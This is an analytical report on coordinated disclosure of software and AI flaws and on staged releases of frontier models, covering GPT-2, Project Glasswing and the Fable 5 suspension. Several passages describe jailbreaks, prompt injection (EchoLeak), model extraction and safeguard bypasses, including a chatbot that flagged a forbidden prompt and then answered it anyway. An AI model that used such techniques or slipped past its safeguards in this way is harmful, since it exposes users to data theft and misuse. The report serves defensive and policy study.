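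The policy has exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a schedule with the developer when a flaw is in software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, or when fixing it requires a change to a technical standard. Reports already in progress on 1 January keep their existing deadlines. The new periods also do not apply to flaws an AI system has found but no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects.

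PHP's fix took 71 days from the first reports, with people working around the clock towards the end. A 30-day window would have closed on 10 September, 41 days before the fix was released. It is uncertain whether the exception for hard-to-update software would have applied, because the repair threatened to disrupt many add-ons but did not require a new standard. Without the exception, publication on that date would have exposed users before a fix was available. Protecting users from flaws like PHP's therefore depends heavily on how readily Anthropic grants more time.

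Anthropic also has a backlog of serious flaws that it has reported but not yet published, even though their 90-day deadlines have passed. It is giving the developers another 30 days before it lists the flaws publicly. If many developers could not meet the old deadline, and the finder was unwilling to enforce it, a shorter one will speed up repairs only if the finder enforces it or helps more with the repairs. Anthropic promises to do both. It will send guidance with every report and a proposed patch where possible, and it will agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports at once.

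### The maintainers' workload

Maintainers had complained about the number of reports long before this announcement. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to a security mailing list about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find whatever a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes his message.

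Stanley was therefore not asking for longer deadlines. An embargo takes work, since somebody has to keep a separate discussion, answer the finder and coordinate distributors. Dropping it for flaws that others will soon find anyway would free time for repairs. He also worried that companies might train models on what maintainers type into them, which could expose the details of a secret flaw to other users. For this reason, he considered keeping AI tools out of the repair of embargoed flaws. That would remove the help that Anthropic counts on to make 30 days realistic.

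Walton replied to Stanley by passing on Anthropic's suggestions that models could sort reports, remove duplicates and draft fixes. He added that a project would first need a thorough set of tests to catch a model's mistakes. Many small projects lack such tests, and writing them would add work before the models saved any.

PHP's figures show the scale of the problem for one important project. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read each report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. Between 1 July and 21 October, they published 15 flaws and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is about one report a day, while they were working on the most serious flaws in PHP's history. Another serious flaw became public two days after the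 October release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that it was still awaiting a fix 27 days later, on the morning of 19 November.

Turning to an outside coordinator sooner could help Anthropic when a project has no working contact address. It is less useful when the maintainers have read the report but are busy with other reports. The coordinator is then one more person they have to answer, unless it also takes over some of the work, such as contacting distributors or arranging help with the fix.

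Operators are under similar strain. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority had outages in November, and there are signs that hurried patching caused some of them. Releasing a fix sooner protects nobody if operators delay installing it because they have learned to distrust updates.

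Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat defends slower preparation for a different reason, arguing in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that the speed of AI cannot replace a process that depends on people and on trust between them. PHP's history partly supports this, because the people involved needed ten weeks even with the best available models. But PHP's team had no deadline in the two years before August 2026 and still had no fix, which is a reason not to give developers unlimited time.

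A single secrecy period for all flaws probably makes less sense now than it did when human researchers found most of them. A flaw that a widely available model can find and one project can repair is a good candidate for a period of 30 days or less. A flaw like PHP's, which affected many other products and took skilled people and a gated model to find, justifies a longer period, with regular checks for signs of attack.

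### The cryptographic findings of November and December

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to remain safe against quantum computers. The papers contain results that one of Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found. One describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the effort grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers want. The other three strengthen the case that some lattice systems are secure.

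A patch cannot fix a mathematical weakness. If an encryption method fails, every product that uses it has to switch to another, which takes years and requires new standards, so an embargo of 30 or 90 days is too short. Publication gave attackers little they could use immediately, since the algorithm needs a powerful quantum computer, and it let other cryptographers examine the attack while governments and companies were still choosing their new systems.

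An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and digital signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST also said it remained confident in them.

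The panel's assessment dates from November, and Anthropic published on the last day of that month, so the panel must have seen the work by the day of publication. It almost certainly saw it earlier, since few experts could judge a new attack of this kind within hours. It is unclear from the dates how long the panel had or whether it could have delayed the papers. But readers who learned of a new attack on the next generation of encryption could learn almost at once that the standards still held, while PHP's users waited about a day between the first alarming news and a fix.

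In the same week, US officials urged organisations to replace their current encryption more quickly because of unpublished findings about it. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and gave no technical details. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the findings were separate from Anthropic's papers, the news site The Record reported in December.

This was staged disclosure with almost all the detail removed. Unlike Project Zero's early notices, it gave operators instructions, which they could follow because replacement systems already existed. But they had to trust that action was urgent, since nobody outside the group that knew the details could check. An official warning about an unpublished flaw in an AI model could work the same way, but only if users could switch to a safer model or do without the affected one.

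## Case reports of flaws disclosed in AI systems

Disclosures of AI flaws are less thoroughly documented than the PHP case, but the main dates and outcomes of six are public. In the first three, the finders reported the flaws directly to developers. The other three went through CERT/CC, whose public notes have numbers beginning with VU.

| Flaw | Finder | Developers told | Published | Repair at publication |
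|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | Google DeepMind and university researchers | OpenAI, 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Incomplete |
| Theft of part of a production model | Google DeepMind, university and OpenAI researchers | Every provider known to be vulnerable | 11 March 2024 | OpenAI and Google had made the attack harder |
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | Microsoft, January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Complete, according to Microsoft |
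| LeftoverLocals (VU#446598) | Trail of Bits | Chip makers, from 11 September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | Some devices only |
| ChatGPT jailbreak (VU#733789) | David Kuszmar | OpenAI, 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | Some, extent unknown |
| Two shared jailbreaks (VU#667211) | David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle | Seven developers, 6 March to 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Unclear |

No finder or developer reported a real attack using any of these flaws before publication. This is weak evidence that none happened, because several of the attacks would have left few traces.

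### Reports made directly to developers

In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an odd request made ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 separate passages. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing the full method. They warned that blocking their request would be easy but would leave the memorised text inside the model. OpenAI blocked it, and in January 2024 security engineers at Dropbox reported a variant that got past the block. OpenAI had enough time in the 90 days to add a filter, but a full repair would probably have meant retraining the model.

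Some of the same researchers worked on the model-stealing attack, which let customers of a hosted model work out some of its secret parameters. With OpenAI's permission, the team copied the final layer of two of the company's smaller models for under $20 and later deleted the copies. It also warned several providers that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on their systems. The team published the method but, at OpenAI's request, left out a number describing the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The omission protected a trade secret but did little to hinder attackers. The team managed without an intermediary because few companies were affected and, unlike most people who find flaws, it had members working at two of them.

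EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mail and documents. It let an outsider extract that information without an employee clicking anything. TechTarget describes it as prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. Microsoft attempted a repair in April 2025 but found related problems in May. Aim Labs, which had reported the flaw, withheld its account until Microsoft had fixed those too. Even if Aim Labs had reported the flaw on the last day of January, a strict 90-day deadline would have passed on 1 May, before the repair was finished.

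Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. As Copilot's operator, it was best placed to look for attacks, but outsiders could not check its conclusion. The providers made all three repairs on their own computers, so customers had nothing to install.

### How CERT/CC handles a report

An intermediary becomes more useful when the finder does not know who is affected or cannot get an answer. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the centre's job as making sure that the parties address the problem and that the public gets correct information. The centre cannot order a company to act, so it applies pressure mainly through publication.

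CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* describes the web platform the centre uses to manage its cases. The table shows how one of these cases, LeftoverLocals, went through the procedure.

| Step | What normally happens | LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder submits a description of the flaw | Trail of Bits reports on 8 September 2023 |
| Review | CERT/CC decides whether to coordinate the case | CERT/CC acknowledges the report on 11 September |
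| Contact | CERT/CC notifies suppliers, reserves a catalogue number and sets a provisional date | AMD replies on 14 September, Qualcomm on 15 September and NVIDIA on 29 September; the date is 11 December |
| Discussion | Finder, suppliers and CERT/CC exchange information | A standards body, Google and Microsoft join; on 22 November the date moves to 16 January |
| Statements | Suppliers say whether they are affected and may comment | Apple, Arm, Imagination, Microsoft and NVIDIA comment |
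| Publication | CERT/CC publishes a note and revises it as suppliers respond | CERT/CC and Trail of Bits publish on 16 January 2024 |

In VINCE, all the participants in a case write in one shared space. CERT/CC adopted this approach because it moves information faster when there are many suppliers, builds trust, and gives the coordinator less to moderate. It probably also makes a leak more damaging, since a careless supplier may have seen everything the others wrote.

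For AI reports, CERT/CC can get help from the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), part of the same Carnegie Mellon institute. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from both groups review reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, a new reporting website, and arrange disclosure if a report warrants it.

### LeftoverLocals

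Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, keep data in a small, fast working memory. Some chips did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left behind. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits describes how its researchers used this flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user of the same machine. They tested 11 devices from seven makers and observed the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. An attacker needed to run a program on the victim's machine, and the researchers found no way to attack from a website.

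Trail of Bits went to CERT/CC first, whereas Boucher and Anderson involved it in the "Trojan Source" case only after 46 days. Starting with an intermediary had benefits. Trail of Bits had seen no leak on its own Imagination device, but Google observed one on other Imagination chips, and Imagination sent its customers a fix for those chips in December. Google also scheduled protections for AMD and Qualcomm chips in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, for the day of publication, so some laptop owners could get protection while AMD was still investigating what to do.

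CERT/CC shares the credit for this with the Khronos Group, which maintains several graphics standards. Trail of Bits thanks Khronos for introducing it to affected suppliers. Trail of Bits' lead researcher, Tyler Sorensen, had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, sponsored by Google. A finder without those connections would have depended more on CERT/CC's contacts.

Apple was much harder to reach. Despite several attempts through CERT/CC, Trail of Bits heard nothing from the company until 13 January, 124 days after CERT/CC began contacting suppliers. On 10 January, the researchers had retested some devices and found that an iPad no longer leaked data but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. In CERT/CC's record, Apple reports that fixes shipped with its M3 and A17 processors. The first phones with the A17 went on sale on 22 September 2023, two weeks after the original report, so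 Apple may have made that fix before it heard from CERT/CC.

The approaching deadline probably prompted some of the answers. Qualcomm's notice of a partial patch, Apple's reply and Google's finding about Imagination all arrived in the last six days. Repairs came more slowly, even with the 36-day extension. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that keeps programs from running in parallel on the chip and clears leftover data between them, but AMD did not have this mode ready at publication.

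Trail of Bits nevertheless released a proof of concept with its account. It judged that amateur programmers could write the part of an attack that steals the data, so withholding the code might not have gained much time. But the disclosure did little to protect most users. Where no patch existed, they would have had to change code deep in other people's libraries. They also had very limited means of noticing a theft, so the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred.

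The official record lists five suppliers as affected and six as unaffected, but "unaffected" covers different situations. NVIDIA, which investigated and concluded that its products did not have the flaw, is listed alongside Microsoft, which replied that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. The unaffected group also includes Vivante Health, a health-care business that CERT/CC may have confused with Vivante, a designer of graphics chips. CERT/CC warns that its notes mainly identify suppliers and not specific products, so owners have to look up their own devices elsewhere.

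### The jailbreak notes of 2025

CERT/CC handled a jailbreak as it would a software vulnerability in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The news site BleepingComputer reported that David Kuszmar, who found the jailbreak, had failed to get help from OpenAI or several government agencies before he turned to CERT/CC, which reached the company. Making that contact may be the most valuable thing an intermediary does for a lone finder.

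CERT/CC also tested the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed the forbidden prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway, several times in a row. The test independently confirmed the report and gave OpenAI a useful detail about the fault, which was that a safeguard had evidently detected the request but had not stopped the answer.

The centre published 45 days after notifying OpenAI, the period it had adopted in 2000. It explained the method well enough that a patient reader could probably have written a prompt, though it printed none. Publishing only partial details offers less protection when an attack consists of ordinary sentences, because readers need little skill to turn a description into a working attack.

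According to CERT/CC, OpenAI had mitigated the flaw by then. The only evidence CERT/CC gave was a comment from a spokesperson, who thanked the finder and mentioned constant work on safety but described no change. The same note lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and records no statement from the company. It also includes no test done after the fix, and BleepingComputer found at about that time that the jailbreak still partly worked.

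Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) combined findings from Kuszmar and a second reporter, Jacob Liddle. Almost the same wording worked on chatbots from several companies. The first jailbreak affected eight services and the second seven of them. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor by itself but thought the shared weakness made an attack more likely.

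The companies had between 17 and 50 days' notice before publication. Five were notified on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the note does not list Microsoft among the companies notified. CERT/CC does not explain these differences. A single publication date is fair only if all companies are notified at about the same time, because testing a new filter for a hosted service can take weeks.

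DeepSeek was the only company whose answer CERT/CC published. Its staff concluded that the model had made up the internal parameters and instructions in the reported example, so nothing secret had leaked. They called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw and promised to further improve the model's protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but named it among the affected services in the same note.

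The note lists the other six companies as "unknown", with no statement from them. Yet CERT/CC wrote that various affected developers had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have replied privately, but readers cannot tell which services changed or whether the changes worked. Judged by CERT/CC's own description of its job, the note warned the public of a real problem but did not give reliable information about the fixes.

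Publication probably created less pressure here than in the LeftoverLocals case. A chip maker that stays silent worries its corporate customers, who have to decide whether their machines are safe. People publish jailbreaks of popular chatbots all the time, so one more official note does a provider little harm.

### What CERT/CC published in 2026

Several of the centre's notes from 2026 concern software built around AI models. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a computer that uses MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents. CERT/CC obtained neither a patch nor a statement during coordination and published anyway on 2 March. It could only warn users, who could then restrict or stop using the framework, but attackers also learned of a flaw with no fix.

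CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a flaw in the Transformers library, which developers widely use to run and train models. The library could save files from a remote source before prompting the user for consent. It still prompted the user before running them, which limited the danger. Later that month, CERT/CC added entries to its *Vulnerability Notes Database* on ExLlamaV3, a program for running language models, and Sentry Seer, an AI tool for finding faults in software.

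These flaws fit the established procedure better than jailbreaks do. The Transformers note lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected, so operators can check whether they have one of them installed. Users of a hosted chatbot have no version number to check, and the provider may change the chatbot several times during an embargo. For this part of AI security, CERT/CC can work much as it has for decades, if the developer responds.

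### CERT/CC's lessons and how well they hold up

AISIRT began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the early lessons that AISIRT's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented at the 2024 RSA security conference. They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system, and that existing security processes are mature but should keep evolving to support AI. They also found that complexity makes AI flaws harder to sort and diagnose, and that tools for finding them were not yet good enough.

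The cases support the lesson that flaws occur throughout a system, since these were in chips, libraries, an office assistant and the models themselves. DeepSeek's reply shows why flaws in language models are hard to diagnose. If a conventional program displays its secret settings, it has leaked them, but a language model may have made them up, and only the developer can easily tell. The complaint about tools now seems outdated for ordinary code, because AI systems now find serious flaws in it.

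It is more debatable whether AI vulnerabilities are simply cyber vulnerabilities. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) applied CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability, under which a jailbreak qualifies, to machine learning. But the paper warned that some of the questions this raised might require a new paradigm for managing vulnerabilities, automated reasoning systems, or both. Under a shared definition, CERT/CC can accept a report, but the developer can still refuse responsibility for the flaw.

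Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that adapting existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because companies keep models and data confidential, so outsiders struggle to reproduce a reported flaw. They add that many attacks work regardless of the model, which makes it unclear who is responsible for the problem, and that researchers do not yet know what information a report needs for others to generalise from it.

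The cases here only partly support their prediction. CERT/CC reproduced the ChatGPT jailbreak through the public service, without seeing the model's parameters, and its usual procedure led to at least partial protection against LeftoverLocals. Confidentiality was a bigger obstacle after the repairs, when outsiders could not see what had changed. The argument about ownership is more convincing because it matches what happened with the shared jailbreaks. Several developers' models had the same weakness, and each developer could treat it as a general limitation of language models for which no one developer was responsible.

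Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and guide those affected. CERT/CC already does part of this work, but AISIRT concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use or are interested in. A flaw in a popular companion chatbot might therefore be a low priority for AISIRT even if it matters a great deal to the public.

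McIlvenny has since also concluded that people who report AI flaws often tell only one company and do not check whether others share the weakness. The 2025 jailbreaks support this concern, and in the LeftoverLocals case, coordination traced a shared flaw to a supplier that the finder's tests had missed. In both cases, CERT/CC was better at warning more companies than at getting them to act. It could improve at getting them to act with little effort by retesting hosted models after a developer claims a repair and publishing the date and result. The retests would not need the developer's cooperation.

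### Disclosures that nobody hears about

Published cases probably make disclosure look more successful than it is. Suppose that developers fix half of 100 reported flaws. If finders publish 60 per cent of the fixed ones and 10 per cent of the others, the public will see 30 successes and five failures, an apparent success rate of 86 per cent. This bias is plausible because a finder whose flaw is fixed has permission to publish and a good story to tell, while bug bounty rules or fear of legal trouble may keep an unsuccessful finder quiet.

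Some finders do the opposite and publish because a developer has ignored them. CERT/CC's notes also reduce the bias somewhat, because the centre publishes unfixed flaws such as MS-Agent's. But the notes include only flaws that somebody has reported and CERT/CC has accepted as cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them.

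Finders may also have nowhere to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Apple, which appear in most of the cases above, all had one. The record therefore largely omits the experiences of people who find flaws in smaller companies' products, who are the most likely to need an intermediary. CERT/CC could provide some of the missing information by publishing how many AI reports it receives, how many it declines, and how many it closes without an answer from the developer.

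## Case reports of models released in stages

A private report protects people only after somebody has found a flaw, so a developer that expects its model to contain undiscovered flaws can also release it in stages. The delay disadvantages everyone who must wait, so it is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to make the wider release safer. In 2019, OpenAI used the time to look for signs of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic used it to let selected organisations repair their software. Anthropic then offered the public a version with filters, which went offline after three days because of a US government order.

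### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released the other three over the next nine months.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions |
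| May | 355 million | Offered the two largest versions to selected researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and watched online forums for misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

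Critics called the delay unnecessary from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, hyping its work and making it harder to reproduce. The method was also well known, so a state or a large company could train its own version while most university researchers had to wait. Two master's students replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing and published their copy on 22 August.

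The last delay probably achieved the least, because the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and anyone could download the students' copy for most of those 11 weeks. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the danger was small, that withholding the best version had worked, or that the people misusing GPT-2 didn't discuss it on forums OpenAI could read. OpenAI could not have reversed any of the four releases, since all were open-weight.

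### Project Glasswing

The danger was easier to demonstrate with Claude Mythos Preview, which built exploits from Firefox and Windows fixes in Anthropic's experiments. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would not release the model publicly but would give access to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. They were to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare.

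Anthropic chose organisations mainly by their role, looking for companies that defend computer systems or supply software on which critical services depend. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic later added about 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies. In June, it said it planned a programme through which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", so the first members had probably joined mostly by invitation.

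By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 of its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought the figures looked "fishy" because almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The ExploitGym experiment partly supports him, since Mythos Preview had only a modest lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though a very large one over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But the experiment measured skill at exploiting flaws, which is different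 from skill at finding them.

A later report by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws reported to open-source projects. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, or 0.6 per cent, as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service as not being vulnerabilities.

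These numbers probably understate what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's count, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The partners received access mainly to make such repairs. VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Developers commonly publish such entries together with a fix, so the ledger may omit some fixes.

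Even if many repairs went uncounted, most of the open-source findings would still be unrepaired. Anthropic released a successor to the public, with filters, nine weeks after Glasswing began. That was far too soon if the delay was meant to let open-source projects finish their repairs. Large companies with their own security staff could do much more in that time, but outsiders cannot check how much they did.

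### Who should get early access

Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast objected to letting a developer decide alone who receives such a model. Their essay for Aspen Digital does not name Glasswing, but the objections apply to it. No single company knows all the technology that power, telephone and financial networks depend on, so its choices will leave gaps. Selected companies also gain an advantage over competitors, and those left out cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or personal connections.

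The Comcast group wanted public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, and in what order access expands. They compared this to vulnerability disclosure, where the procedure is public but the flaws stay secret until the right time. Comcast runs a large communications network and would be an obvious candidate for access under such rules, but the group's argument about gaps is still sound, because an attacker can choose whichever company had no chance to prepare.

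US officials, by contrast, worried that too many organisations were getting access. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that the government approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access when the government asked. Other news reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

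An embargo involves the same trade-off between protecting more people and risking a leak. Anthropic could at least revoke a member's access, but that would not undo what the member had already done with the model.

### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. The classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 had no such restrictions on cybersecurity and was available only to approved users, at first those who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology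 ones.

The public therefore got most of the model's abilities immediately and had to wait only for the dangerous ones. The weakness of this arrangement is that anyone who found a sufficiently broad jailbreak for Fable 5 would have the same access to the dangerous abilities as the approved users of Mythos 5.

Anthropic had tested for jailbreaks. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them in time. It began keeping all customers' data for 30 days to help with detection.

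### How Fable 5 went offline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells US officials about a jailbreak his researchers have found |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
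| 26 June | The government lets named organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Accounts differ on how the government found out. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

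The order required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked all users from both models but kept its other models available.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it had uncovered were minor and already known. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, agreed that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 100 security leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

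Anthropic later published more specific evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

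That is a strong argument about harm but a weaker one about the safeguards. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse, and said it blocks automatic exploit generation. The filters had therefore apparently let through one example of something Anthropic meant them to stop, within two days of release.

### The government's case

Officials gave several reasons for the order, not all of them about the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials believed they had "proof". Officials also thought Mythos was more dangerous than any other model on the market, so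 a gap in its safeguards mattered more.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes officials who accused Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing that a jailbreak was possible. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both sides may be describing the same calls, in which Amodei argued that the jailbreak was minor while officials wanted a promise to act.

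China was another concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. The law firm called it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

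Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and said none was required. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the evaluation behind the order must have been based mainly on something other than CAISI's view of the safeguards.

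The government's more persuasive argument is about uncertainty. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had got past the main barrier to a model they considered uniquely dangerous, and they could not know within a day whether a broader method existed. They could suspend a hosted model and restore it later, but could not undo an attack. However, every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks, which weakens the argument, and Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop all new releases. Suspending Mythos 5 as well took a defensive tool away from organisations that did not need a jailbreak to use it.

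### The repair and its conditions

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The figure applies to the technique in the report, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for altered versions. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a retrained filter was much better at stopping further attacks of the reported kind than at stopping altered versions. Even a success rate below 1 per cent could let a persistent attacker through eventually, though the many attempts needed might attract attention.

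The government wanted commitments from Anthropic as well as a filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In his letter of 26 June, he had also reserved the right to change the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

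This gave the government a large say in who gets early access to frontier models. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners first, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had made it voluntary to share models with the government before release, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to use against those that did not do so.

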